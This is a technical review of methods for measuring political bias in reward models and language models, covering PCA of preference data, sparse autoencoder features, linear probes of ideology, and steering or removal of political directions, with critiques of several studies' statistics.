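PCA's results depend little on what the annotators chose. If an annotator had made the opposite choice, z would become −z, but its contribution to the covariance, z times its transpose, would stay the same. The labels matter only because PCA normally subtracts the average of z first, and that average shows which features annotators favoured overall. In the terms used above, PCA describes measurable preferences much better than expressed ones.

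In an extreme case, PCA can rank the decisive feature last. Suppose the answers in each pair differ by 1 unit on politics and 3 units on style, and annotators always choose the left-leaning answer. Then z, the chosen answer minus the rejected one, is +1 on politics in every pair, but +3 on style in half the pairs and −3 in the other half. After PCA subtracts the averages, style has a variance of 9 and politics has a variance of 0. The first component is therefore style, which had no influence on the choices.

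Luo and colleagues offer a derivation that links preference learning to PCA, but it has a sign problem. They start from the Bradley-Terry objective with a penalty of ρ times the squared length of w, and assume that z averages zero. For small t, they approximate 1 − σ(t) as ½ + ct, which leads to Σw = (2ρ/c)·w. But c is −¼, so w would need a negative variance, which is impossible unless w is zero. Without the assumption about the average, the same approximation gives

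(¼Σ + 2ρI)·w = ½·(mean of z),

where I is the identity matrix. The learned direction therefore depends on the average difference between preferred and rejected answers, and it needn't match any component. The researchers themselves describe the link as approximate and note that the sign of a component is arbitrary.

The method can still be useful. In one test, 100 PCA components from a small Gemma-based reward model were weighted using five examples of a new preference, such as a taste for humour. Average accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 71.4% for an ordinary reward model. But 100 random directions weighted in the same way reached 84.8%, so most of the improvement did not depend on PCA.

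It is unknown whether any of the components is political. The researchers tested for qualities such as safety, reasoning, storytelling and scientific rigour, and did not examine the components one by one. Each component could be tested by using it to score matched pairs of political statements, but some would appear political by chance. With 80 pairs, the best of 100 independent components that contain no political information would still score the left-leaning statement higher about 64% of the time. Any promising component would therefore have to give similar results on a fresh set of pairs.

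### What embeddings and feature names can distort

The features that Movva and colleagues found depend on an embedding model that no reward model uses. Two answers can be far apart in the embeddings and close together in a reward model's hidden state, or the reverse. The embeddings also lose some information, since a regression on all 1,536 embedding values had an average AUC of about 0.70, well below the reward model's 0.766.

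A call to increase regulation and a call to reduce it share a topic and most of their vocabulary, so their embeddings may be close together, while a switch from paragraphs to bullet points may change the embedding more. The autoencoder learns to reproduce the differences between embeddings, so a small one is unlikely to get one of its 32 features. Rare subjects can get a feature, such as PRISM's feature about Israel and Palestine, which occurs in only 2% of pairs. But the lack of a left-right feature is weak evidence that annotators had no left-right preference. Training a sparse autoencoder on the reward model's own activations avoids the mismatch with the embedding model, but not the problems with naming features.

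A feature's description can mislead because it only has to correlate significantly with the feature. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 would be enough, although Movva and colleagues report that most descriptions fit well. In PRISM, a feature described as a neutral, formal tone without partisan language raised the win rate by 9%, but another, described as avoiding personal opinions in a neutral, informational tone, lowered it by 8%. The second may reflect evasive answers. Someone who saw only one of these features could conclude that annotators like neutrality or that they dislike it, depending on which one they saw.

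Work on sparse autoencoders has found similar problems more generally. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that an accurate description may fit many features and so fail to identify the one it was written for. *DECODE* (2026) discusses features that seem to track a concept but miss arbitrary cases, which a different feature picks up. A feature named "supports gun control" might miss some answers that support gun control, and its effect on the win rate would then be only part of that position's effect.

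In Community Alignment, 60.4% of annotators' written explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive ones, so the features often reflect something the annotators noticed. But a complaint about irrelevant environmental advice would count as a match for the sustainability feature, so matching can't distinguish a political objection from a practical one. A reward model trained on the same labels can learn to penalise the subject whichever objection the annotator had.

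## Reading political position from activations

Preference data show what a reward model could have learned about politics, but not what it represents internally. To find that out, researchers train probes on a model's activations. In several studies, probes trained on language models predicted politicians' ideology or party well. But much of this success may come from recognising parties, topics or individual people, and none of these studies examined a reward model.

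### How a linear probe works

A researcher runs labelled texts through the model and records the activations at a chosen place in the network. The researcher then trains a probe to predict each text's label from its activations, leaving the network unchanged. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, researchers first developed probes to study linguistic structure and now also use them to locate information in particular layers and to detect hidden behaviours.

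For a numerical label such as a DW-NOMINATE score, a common choice is ridge regression. It predicts θ·x and chooses the weights θ that minimise

Σ (y − θ·x)² + λ‖θ‖².

The first part adds up the squared errors over all texts. The second part is the regularisation, a penalty on large weights whose strength is λ. If the label has only two values, such as Republican or Democrat, researchers usually fit a logistic regression instead:

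P(Republican) = σ(θ·x + b).

In both cases θ is a direction in the space of activations, and it serves as the estimated political axis.

Kim and colleagues trained ridge probes on three seven-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna. They wrote one prompt for each of 552 US politicians: everyone who served in the 116th Congress (2019–2021) and the president. The prompt asked for a statement by the politician and started the reply with "In 2019, [name] said that". The researchers then recorded the output of every attention head, a component that carries information from one word to another. They trained one probe per head, which came to 1,024 probes for Llama 2, with its 32 layers of 32 heads.

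Each head outputs 128 numbers. Each probe was trained on half of the politicians (276) and tested on the other half. With so few examples per weight, a probe can easily fit noise. The best Llama 2 probe reached a rank correlation of 0.818 with DW-NOMINATE when λ was 0, 0.854 when λ was 1, and 0.843 when λ was 1,000.

The best attention heads in Mistral and Vicuna reached correlations of 0.846 and 0.861. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised the correlations slightly, to between 0.864 and 0.885. Most of the predictive heads were in the middle layers.

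Two checks suggest that the relationship these probes found is real and roughly linear. Small neural networks, which can also fit curved relationships, did about as well as the linear probes, with correlations of 0.855, 0.838 and 0.872. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the scores among the politicians, the best correlation fell to about 0.15, roughly what the best of 1,024 uninformative probes should reach by chance. Picking the best head therefore can't explain a correlation of 0.85.

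### Ideology or party?

The two parties in Congress hardly overlap on DW-NOMINATE, so a probe that identified only each politician's party could achieve most of the 0.85 correlation. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that the probe measures finely graded positions from left to right.

Suppose the parties are equally large and every Democrat is to the left of every Republican. If a probe separates the parties perfectly but orders the members of each at random, its rank correlation is the share of the variance in ranks that lies between the parties. With ranks rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the party averages are ¼ and ¾, so the variance between parties is 1/16. The total variance is 1/12. The correlation is therefore

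(1/16) / (1/12) = 0.75.

If the probe gives all members of a party the same value, the correlation is √0.75, or 0.866. A list of party labels would therefore correlate as strongly as the best single heads.

Ridge probes almost never produce exact ties, which makes 0.75 the fairer comparison. Under the same assumptions, a probe that also gets some of the order within parties right scores

overall correlation = 0.75 + 0.25 · (correlation within each party).

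An overall correlation of 0.854 would then imply about 0.42 within parties. This suggests that the probes pick up some of the ideological differences between members of the same party, but much less than the overall correlation suggests. The estimate is indirect because Kim and colleagues report no results within parties, although they could compute them from the predictions they already have. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians* (2023) made the comparison separately for Democrats and Republicans, using scores derived from a model's answers rather than its activations.

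The study's other measures don't settle whether the probes detect more than party. The probes explained about 82% of the variance in DW-NOMINATE scores, but party alone would explain 90% if the party averages were 0.9 apart and members spread around them with a standard deviation of 0.15. The researchers also tried to scramble the scale by replacing each score y with sin(10y), and the best correlation fell only to about 0.55. Party may explain this too, because the transformed scores can still differ by party. For example, a Democrat at −0.4 gets 0.76 and a Republican at 0.5 gets −0.96.

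*Ideology as a Problem* (2026) provides some evidence for a graded axis. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, texts labelled left, centre and right fell in roughly that order along one main direction, for both globalisation and the economy. Three categories test for a graded axis better than two, but a text that mixes arguments from both sides might also fall in the middle without expressing a moderate position.

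### What the model knows about a name

Kim and colleagues' prompts contain a politician's name and little else, so a model might have memorised the published scores. To check for this, the researchers tested the probes on news outlets without retraining them. They replaced the politician in the prompt with one of 400 outlets and compared the predictions with left-to-right ratings from the company Ad Fontes Media. The correlations were 0.798 for Llama 2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna.

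The result on news outlets is the study's best evidence for a general axis, because outlets have no party membership or voting record for the model to memorise. But outlets do have reputations, and a model that has read many descriptions of Fox News as conservative could place it correctly without representing what makes an argument conservative.

Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a thesis at Brown University, tested how much the name contributes. The thesis repeated the experiment with three models and got the same 0.854 for Llama 2. It then used the same names in a task that has nothing to do with politics, spelling each name backwards. These are the correlations for the best head in each condition:

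| Condition | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| US politicians, political prompt | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| US politicians, spelling the name backwards | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| Members of the European Parliament, political prompt | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

The spelling task gave correlations close to the 0.75 that party alone would produce. The political prompt raised them by 0.08 to 0.20. The prompt may bring out the order of members within each party, or it may only help the model retrieve the party of obscure members. Results within each party would help distinguish these explanations.

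Reward models seldom score answers that appear alongside a politician's name. Probes trained on political texts are therefore closer to a reward model's task than probes trained on politicians' names, which give indirect evidence of what the model might represent.

### Reading party from tweets

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress from 2016 to 2023 through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and recorded the hidden state at the last token in every layer. Tam then trained a logistic regression on each layer to predict the party of the tweet's author.

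The measure is the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a more Republican score than a randomly chosen Democratic one. It was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first five layers, passed 0.92 by layer 14, and then rose only slightly. At layer 18, which Tam also used for steering, it was 0.945 over all the tweets and 0.935 in cross-validation, which is the fairer test because the probe predicts tweets it was not trained on.

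When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. Tam concludes that the model encodes much more about partisanship than its answers show. That may be true, but the comparison is uneven, because the probe was trained on about 150,000 labelled tweets in each round of cross-validation and the model got no examples. The results also use different measures, AUC for the probe and accuracy for the model's answers.

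A more serious concern is that the same authors may appear in the training and test data. Tam used five-fold cross-validation, but the paper doesn't say that all of an author's tweets were kept in the same fold. Even with a thousand authors, the dataset would have about 190 tweets from each, so a random split would put nearly every author in both sets. A probe could then learn to recognise a politician's habits instead of their party's. Tam mentions that Rand Paul, a Republican senator, tweets "Happy Festivus" every December. The greeting isn't partisan, but a probe that saw it from some years in training could label the others correctly. How much this raises the AUC is unknown. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by using only one prompt per politician.

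Vocabulary and topic could also account for much of the signal. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that everyday words in discussions of general topics, as well as explicitly political words, give partisan cues. The differences are likely to be larger in Congress, because the parties choose different subjects. Tam used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations at layer 18 into 32,768 features and examined the ten with the most weight in predicting party. One of the clearest Republican features responded to attacks on the administration over tax collection, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and one of the clearest Democratic features responded to voting rights and democracy. Five of the ten were recognisably partisan in this way, but a feature that responds to a subject mostly one party raises does not necessarily represent a position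 on that subject.

The low AUC in the early layers is weak evidence that vocabulary isn't enough, because Tam used only the last token's activations, which in the first few layers can contain little information from the rest of the tweet. A better baseline would give the probe all the words but none of the context. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) trains such a probe on fixed word vectors, and its code runs on any labelled set of texts. If this kind of probe reached 0.90 on the congressional tweets, we would learn little from Llama's 0.935 about how Llama represents politics.

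### One axis or several?

Tam also tried a simpler direction, the average activation for Republican tweets minus the average for Democratic ones. Its AUC at layer 18 was only 0.715. Tam thinks the gap between this and 0.945 suggests that the model represents partisanship in more than one dimension.

A single political axis could produce a similar gap. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, politics and style. The two parties' tweets are 2 units apart on politics with a standard deviation of 1, and 1 unit apart on style with a standard deviation of 6. If the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, politics alone has an AUC of 0.92. The difference-of-means direction, (2, 1), includes the noisy style coordinate and has an AUC of only 0.71. A logistic regression would give style almost no weight. So the gap mainly shows that the difference of means picks up large variation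 unrelated to party. A more direct test of the number of dimensions would be to remove the probe's direction from the activations, train a new probe on what is left, and check whether it still predicts party.

At a reward model's last layer, the difference of means accounts for the whole reward gap, including any part that comes from style. The probe's direction is the better estimate of the political part, though it is still imperfect.

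Results from Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, are consistent with this explanation. They had GPT-4o write opposing statements about the same news events, so topic varied much less between the sides than it does in tweets. In Llama 3 8B, the difference of means classified 92% of held-out statements correctly, close to the linear probe's 96%. It did much worse in some smaller models, perhaps partly because it used zero as the dividing line, which is not necessarily the neutral point.

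Their main purpose was to replace the single left-right axis with four:

- economic, from equality to markets
- diplomatic, from a global to a national outlook
- civil, from liberty to authority
- social, from progress to tradition

Linear probes classified 92% to 96% of statements correctly on average across eight open models with one to eight billion parameters, using the best layer for each dimension. On statements from other sources, a probe trained on a single left-right axis lost accuracy, while the four specialised probes remained accurate. This is evidence that a single axis can blur real distinctions. However, the test was not fully independent, because some of the new statements were based on the 8values political quiz, which had also supplied the definitions of the four dimensions.

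Hu and colleagues also compared the directions. In layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing position, had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction for civil authority, a right-wing one. (A value of 1 means the two directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles.) By layer 28 the similarity was −0.17. The researchers conclude that the model does not distinguish the two concepts in early layers but separates them later. But they found these directions with principal component analysis, so in an early layer the directions may well reflect a feature of the writing that the economic and civil statements share, rather than politics.

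For a reward model, the practical consequence is that an auditor should train separate probes for economic and cultural positions.

### Outside the United States

Kim and colleagues' probes transferred unevenly to other countries. The researchers asked Llama 2 for statements by members of 411 parties around the world and compared the probes' predictions with scores from the Manifesto Project, which codes parties' election programmes from left to right. The overall correlation was 0.531. It was above 0.84 in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and Britain, but weak or negative in some other countries. Each country has only a few parties, so the national figures are imprecise.

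Nourji trained new probes for 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004, using left-right scores based on their votes. The correlations were far lower than for Congress (see the table above). Probes for members of Congress from the same years reached 0.80 to 0.87, so the age of the data does not explain the difference.

The correlations of 0.42 and 0.67 for the European Parliament are most likely low because the models can't identify many of its members. With k equal groups that don't overlap, the groups and their order alone give a correlation of 1 − 1/k², which is already 0.94 for four groups. The Parliament has several political groups, and although they overlap somewhat, a model that could identify each member's group should have done much better. The probes in *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space* (2025) suit multi-party systems better.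 They predict a party from a policy statement and an opinion on it, and each party has its own direction, so the parties don't have to fall on a line.

Nourji also ranked the attention heads by how well they predicted ideology. The rankings for Congress and the European Parliament correlated with each other at 0.85 to 0.92, and with the ranking for the spelling task at 0.48 to 0.62. This may mean that the same heads handle politics in both systems. But the two political conditions also share a prompt format, which the spelling task lacks, so the heads might instead specialise in recalling facts about a named person who is about to speak. Using the political prompt to predict something else, such as the politician's age, would help distinguish these explanations. The correlations also don't show whether left and right point the same way inside the heads.

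### When the context moves the axis

A probe trained in one context may give misleading readings in another. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican and examined how its activations changed. They measured the positions of 9,493 common words on a liberal-conservative axis and a good-bad axis, both built from pairs of opposite words.

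Without any instruction, a word's closeness to "liberal" or "conservative" was unrelated to its closeness to "good" (r = 0.02). With a persona, words closer to that persona's own label were closer to "good" (r = 0.75 for liberal, 0.79 for conservative). Seven other models changed in much the same way. The changes resembled the differences between word vectors trained on liberal and on conservative media, so they probably reflect how liberals and conservatives use language.

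The personas affected probes for other concepts too. The researchers trained a linear probe to separate true from false statements on uncontroversial subjects, with no persona. They then applied it to disputed claims that liberals tend to endorse. The median probability of "true" was 86% without a persona and 98% with the liberal one, but fell well below 50% with the conservative one. The probe stayed accurate on uncontroversial statements throughout.

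Nobody has tested whether this happens in reward models, but it plausibly could. A user's mention of being conservative in the prompt might shift the activations in roughly the way a persona does. A probe trained on bare statements could then give wrong readings for answers in real conversations. The effect may be especially large at the last token, where a reward model computes its score. When Kozlowski and colleagues instead averaged over all tokens after the instruction, the differences between personas were about half as large.

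A reward model's weights w define a learned version of "good". If the liberal-conservative and good-bad axes are unrelated in an ordinary chat model, as the good-bad result suggests, does preference training make them more similar?

### Probes on reward models

No published study appears to have probed a reward model for partisanship. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest work. It introduces MRMBench, a benchmark that tests whether a linear classifier can use a reward model's last hidden state to predict an answer's harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

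In the easier version, with two labels per quality, the best reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The largest gain was on harmlessness, from 80.4% to 90.9%. Huo and colleagues say in one place that such baselines were also trained as reward models, but their discussion treats Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the model before preference training. If the discussion is right, most of what the classifier can read was already present before that training.

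Some scores are hard to interpret. Five reward models from three different families all got exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests their classifiers gave every answer the more common label. On harmlessness, UltraRM and a much smaller Gemma-based model both got exactly 54.5%, while a Llama 2 chat model of UltraRM's size got 78.1%. Either preference training can make a quality harder to read from the last layer, or the classifiers for these models failed to learn. A political probe should therefore use equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning texts, so that guessing always scores about 50%.

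Huo and colleagues also try to show which qualities a reward model relies on by measuring how close an answer's hidden state is to the typical hidden state for each quality. This is evidence that the model encodes these qualities, not that it uses them to score answers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) also describes this limitation of probes.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Do reward models encode what their labels claim*, describes probes on ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 objectives. Each probe predicted whether an answer scored above the median on one objective. The probes were almost guaranteed to succeed, because ArmoRM computes those scores from the same hidden state with a linear layer. A political probe would not have this problem if its labels came from outside the model.

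Other tools could be adapted to politics. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' biases about length, uncertainty and the position of answers correspond to roughly linear directions, although some other failures do not. *SAFER* (2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on a reward model, picks out the features that differ most between preferred and rejected answers, and has GPT-4o rate how relevant each is to safety. Asking GPT-4o about political content instead would be a small change. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so each score can be traced to a few features.

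### The comparison that is missing

A political probe would almost certainly succeed on any capable reward model. To learn what preference training contributes, researchers would have to train the same probe on three models:

1. the language model from which the reward model was built
2. the reward model
3. a copy trained in the same way on the same preference pairs, but with the labels shuffled at random.

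The third model shows what further training does when the labels carry no information. The possible results would mean different things:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The probe does equally well on all three | The reward model inherited its encoding of politics |
| It does better on the reward model than on the other two | Learning the preferences made politics easier to read |
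| It does worse on the reward model than on the other two | Learning the preferences removed political information |
| The reward model and the shuffled copy differ from the original in the same way | Further training changed the activations, whatever the labels |

A fourth model, trained on preferences between answers to maths problems, would be a useful further control. A reward model has to judge a whole answer at its last token, so it may learn to gather all kinds of information there, including information about politics. Training on shuffled labels does little to encourage this. The maths model would test whether this general effect is enough to explain a better result.

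*The Neutral Mask* (2026), a companion to Tam's study, is a partial precedent. It took the partisan direction found in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used it to measure partisanship in both that model and its base version, on 84 prompts ranging from abortion to cooking a steak. It concludes that alignment training left the partisan structure intact. But a direction fitted to one model may be less accurate on another for reasons unrelated to politics. It would be safer to train a probe on each model and also apply it to the others.

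Accuracy may not be sensitive enough for this comparison, because Hu and colleagues' probes were already right more than 90% of the time on ordinary chat models, which leaves little room for improvement. Researchers could also report how far apart the two sides are along the probe's direction, relative to the spread within each side, since that can keep growing after accuracy nears 100%. The reward models that Christian and colleagues trained on identical data from different base models would be a good place to start, because they would also show whether the choice of base model matters more than the preference data.

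## Changing the axis and watching the score

A successful probe shows that a researcher can predict political position from a model's activations, but the model's output may not depend on that information. In case A of the first section's example, the score depends only on style. To test whether the output does depend on it, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. They have done this along political directions in chat models, and along directions for length, hedging and answer position in reward models. None of these studies changed a political direction in an ordinary reward model. The nearest substitute is a reward that its builders wrote as a sum of named terms, two of them political.

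### Removing a direction and adding one

Let h be the activations at some layer and p a direction of length 1 that a researcher takes to represent politics. To remove the direction, the researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (p·h)·p.

To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of it:

h′ = h + α·p,

where α sets the strength and sign of the push. The rest of the network then runs as usual on h′. If the score changes, it depends on that direction.

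It may still not depend on politics, because p may contain other things. At the last hidden state, where the score is w·h + b, this can make removal meaningless. Let Δ be the mean hidden state of the left-leaning texts minus that of the right-leaning ones. Removing p changes the reward gap from w·Δ to

w·Δ − (p·Δ)(w·p).

If p is the difference of means itself, scaled to length 1, the second term equals the first and the gap becomes exactly zero, whatever caused it. For the three cases of the earlier example, removal gives these gaps:

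| Case | Original gap | True political axis removed | Difference of means removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no gap, politics not used | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: gap comes from style | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C: gap comes from politics | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Only the true axis distinguishes case B from case C. Removing the difference of means in case B also introduces a political bias. It changes the weights on politics and style from (0, 1) to about (−0.24, 0.94), so the model now scores a left-leaning text 0.47 points below an equally well-written right-leaning one. Neither a repeat of the political test nor a general benchmark would reveal this bias, because the original gap is gone and the preference for good style is almost intact.

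Steering at the last hidden state is no more informative. It adds α·(w·p) to every score, which a researcher can calculate without running the model. When the change is made at an earlier layer, the remaining layers process it, so running the model gives new information about its effect on the score. The researcher still needs to derive the axis from texts that differ in little besides politics.

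### Steering a chat model

Tam tested the partisan direction found in congressional tweets by having Llama 3.1 8B Instruct complete 150 unfinished sentences about contested issues. Tam shifted the model's hidden state along this direction at layer 18 of 32, which leaves enough later layers for the shift to affect the text. The shifts were 15% to 30% of the hidden state's length.

The direction of the push reversed the stance of some completions. "Medicare for All would" led to a promise of more equitable health insurance for every American with a push to the left, and to "a nightmare for taxpayers" with a push to the right. Other completions changed mainly in style. Both completions about repealing Obamacare opposed repeal, but the leftward one quoted a Democratic politician and the rightward one cited medical charities.

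Steering also changed the model's answers to some prompts that don't mention politics. When asked where in the US to move, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle after leftward steering, and cheaper cities such as Omaha and Tulsa after rightward steering. Its advice on buying a car did not become politically slanted.

Many steered completions contained invented attributions. The rightward answer on Medicare, for example, credited a Republican congressman, Mo Brooks, with a specific estimate of the tax increase. Tam could not trace such statements to the people named, who usually belonged to the political camp the steering favored. Steering may therefore influence whom the model misquotes, but the model also invented a newspaper byline on a prompt about enlarging the Supreme Court after Tam had removed the partisan direction, so it can make up attributions without being steered.

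The results for the Supreme Court prompt were also reversed. The leftward completion had Barack Obama calling expansion of the Court a threat to democracy, and the rightward one argued that a law adding justices would be constitutional. So on two of the five political prompts that Tam presents in detail, a rightward push did not produce the usual Republican position. Tam calls the effects systematic but gives no count over the 150 prompts and no comparison with random pushes of the same size. The examples are good evidence that the direction affects the text, but weaker evidence that it controls the political stance.

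Removing the direction had uneven effects. The model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with plain biography, but it responded to the Medicare prompt with a conservative argument about patient care and doctors' autonomy. Tam suggests three explanations: the lean may be spread throughout the model's weights, partisanship may occupy more than one direction, or later layers may rebuild what the intervention removed.

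Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, steered a language model along directions that predict DW-NOMINATE scores and tested the steered model on several political tasks. The directions carried over well to detecting political bias in text but less well to simulating how people vote, and the effects differed between liberal and conservative outputs. Zhang concludes that the model encodes ideology in several partly separate structures. If a direction's effect varies this much between political tasks, its effect on a chatbot's text is a poor guide to its effect on a reward model's score.

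### A probe's zero is not political neutrality

*The Neutral Mask* suggests a fourth explanation for the uneven removals. The study compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. These are the scores of its 84 prompts along the same partisan direction at layer 18, where a positive score means closer to Republican tweets:

| | Base model | Aligned model |
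|---|---|---|
| Lowest to highest score | −0.500 to 1.253 | −0.011 to 0.388 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

The range shrank by a factor of more than four, but the base model's range depends heavily on one prompt about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The standard deviation, which is less sensitive to a single prompt, fell by a factor of about 3.4.

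The aligned model's mean score of +0.169 is further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet, at +0.080. Yet its answers to the political prompts were balanced summaries of different views, so a score of zero on this probe can't mean political neutrality.

Part of the offset comes from style. *The Neutral Mask* splits the aligned model's scores into contributions from sparse autoencoder features. The largest comes from a feature for formal, structured writing with numbered points and cited statistics. Of the 20 tweets that activated this feature most, 18 were by Republicans. The probe therefore scores a format typical of chatbot answers as slightly Republican.

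Most of the offset, 0.114 of the 0.169, is a constant in the autoencoder. The paper explains this constant as the position of the average congressional tweet, but that doesn't fit its other figures. Democratic tweets average −0.086 and Republican tweets +0.080, so the average of all the tweets must lie between these values, closer to zero than the constant.

This matters for removal because subtracting the direction sets the score to zero. For the aligned model's typical prompt, that is a leftward shift of 0.169, about the same as the distance between the average Republican and the average Democratic tweet. What looks like neutralising the model may in fact push it to the left. A safer method is to replace each score with the average over a politically balanced set of texts in the same format:

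h′ = h − (p·h − m)·p,

where m is that average. At a reward model's last layer, the choice of m shifts every score equally and so doesn't affect comparisons. At earlier layers it can.

### Did alignment training disconnect the axis?

*The Neutral Mask* also steered both models along individual features. When the researcher steered the base model along a feature for attacks on the Biden administration, it completed a sentence about federal diversity programmes by calling them "a joke". The aligned model, steered the same way, gave a balanced description. The paper concludes that alignment training cut the causal path from the model's partisan structure to its text.

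That conclusion is too strong, because Tam's first study changed the text of the same aligned model by steering along the full direction. The size of the push may explain the difference. At the highest strength, the anti-Biden feature moved the partisan score by 1.46 and the full direction moved it by 12. Changing the aligned model's text may take a bigger push than changing the base model's. One could test this by increasing the push along each feature until it moves the partisan score as far as the full direction does.

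The examples for the base model are also less clear than they look. When steered along a feature for progressive advocacy, the model wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege", but it had written the same words without steering.

The study also covers only one model. Its probe comes from the aligned version, so the paper warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan positions. If the aligned model received the prompts in its chat format, the activations may all have come from the same closing marker, which could narrow the range of scores regardless of politics. Llama 3.1's developers also used no reinforcement learning. They relied on supervised fine-tuning, keeping the best of several sampled answers, and direct preference optimization, so a model optimized against a reward model's scores might turn out differently.

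### Removing directions from reward models

Fein and colleagues came closest to the experiment that an audit needs. For each bias, they subtracted the mean last hidden state of one set of answers from that of another, removed the resulting direction and scored new answers. For hedging, the two sets were the same answers with and without an opening that expressed doubt. Removing the hedging direction cut the accuracy penalty for hedged correct answers from an average of 22.6 percentage points to almost zero. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, averaged 70.1% both before and after.

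The removal could work this well because only the hedge differed within each pair, leaving little else for the direction to reflect. Political pairs can't be matched as closely, since changing an answer's political position also changes its arguments and often its tone.

Agreement with the user was much harder to remove. In a Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B, removing the direction for agreement reduced how often the model favoured a user's wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0% on one set of reasoning tasks. But it also reduced how often the model accepted a user's correct suggestion when it would have been wrong by itself, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The direction evidently also carried useful information.

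Politics could behave like hedging or like agreement, and a test by Fein and colleagues would help tell which. They trained a classifier on the activations, removed the direction it had learned from those activations, and trained another. For length, the AUC in one Llama-based reward model fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so a single direction carried nearly all the linear information. In the smallest Skywork model, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770. The same test on left-leaning and right-leaning texts would show how much political information remains after one axis is removed.

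Their results also show that measuring the outcome in points can be misleading. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction shrank the average score difference between preferred and rejected answers on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 points to 5.2, with almost no change in accuracy. A political gap could shrink by three quarters in the same way without the model becoming any more even-handed. Such a change of scale would not affect the share of matched pairs that each side wins.

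Finally, the team tested whether removing a length direction affects which answers get chosen. A reward model picked the best of 64 answers to each prompt, as developers sometimes do. Removing the direction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length among those answers from 0.10 to 0.04. For these open-ended prompts, the researchers built a new length direction instead of reusing the one from maths problems. A political direction found in short slogans may likewise need to be rebuilt for full answers.

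### Sparse autoencoders on reward models

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to change features narrower than a whole axis. Two studies have used them to work with safety features in reward models, each intervening at a different point.

*SAFER* changes the training data. It trained small Llama-based reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs about safety and identified 32 safety features in the activations. It then used these features to find the pairs that most strongly favoured safe answers, reversed the labels on some of them, and trained new models. Reversing 5% of labels this way lowered the larger model's safety score from 94.9 to 75.1, while its score for ordinary chat stayed at about 90. Reversing 5% at random left the safety score at 93.9.

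The features therefore identify the pairs that teach a reward model about safety. Nobody changed the features inside a running model, so the experiment doesn't show directly that the score depends on them. The same procedure could find any pairs that teach a political preference, but researchers would have to select features by comparing left-leaning with right-leaning answers. *SAFER* compares preferred with rejected answers, which would miss any political feature that doesn't correlate with annotators' choices.

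*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* intervenes in the scoring itself. Its model, called SARM, places an autoencoder halfway through the network, discards the later layers and computes

score = Σ wᵢ·zᵢ,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the text and wᵢ is its weight. Raising one weight by 0.1 raises a text's score by 0.1·zᵢ and leaves the score unchanged wherever the feature is inactive. When the researchers changed the weights of several safety features, scores shifted as expected on the target data and hardly moved elsewhere.

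If SARM had a feature for conservative arguments, the feature's weight would directly measure how much the model used it in scoring, provided the feature's name was accurate. *The Neutral Mask* has an example of how a name can mislead. The tweets that most activated one of its features were about social justice, but in the base model the feature also responded to prompts about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car. Lowering the weight of such a feature in a reward model would also change the scores of breakfast advice.

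### The missing experiment

A researcher could combine these methods to test whether politics affects an ordinary reward model's scores. They would first estimate separate axes for economic and cultural questions at a middle layer, using answers in which style varies independently of position, as in the benchmark by Ghate and colleagues. They would then steer new right-leaning answers leftward and record how much their scores change.

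The size of the push should match real differences between texts. If d is the average distance between the two sides along the axis, adding d·p moves a right-leaning answer about as far as its left-leaning counterpart. The researcher can then calculate

share of the gap explained = average change in score / reward gap.

With the true axis, this share is 0% in case B and 100% in case C. Much larger pushes could move the activations outside the range the model normally handles, where a change in score would mean little.

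The result also needs a comparison with other directions. Random directions are a weak control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and w is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so almost any direction learned from real text will affect the score more. Directions for tone, length and confidence, each scaled to its own natural distance, are a stronger control. Another is to shuffle the left and right labels, recompute the axis and scale it to the original axis's length. The shuffled axis reflects ordinary variation between texts but no consistent political difference.

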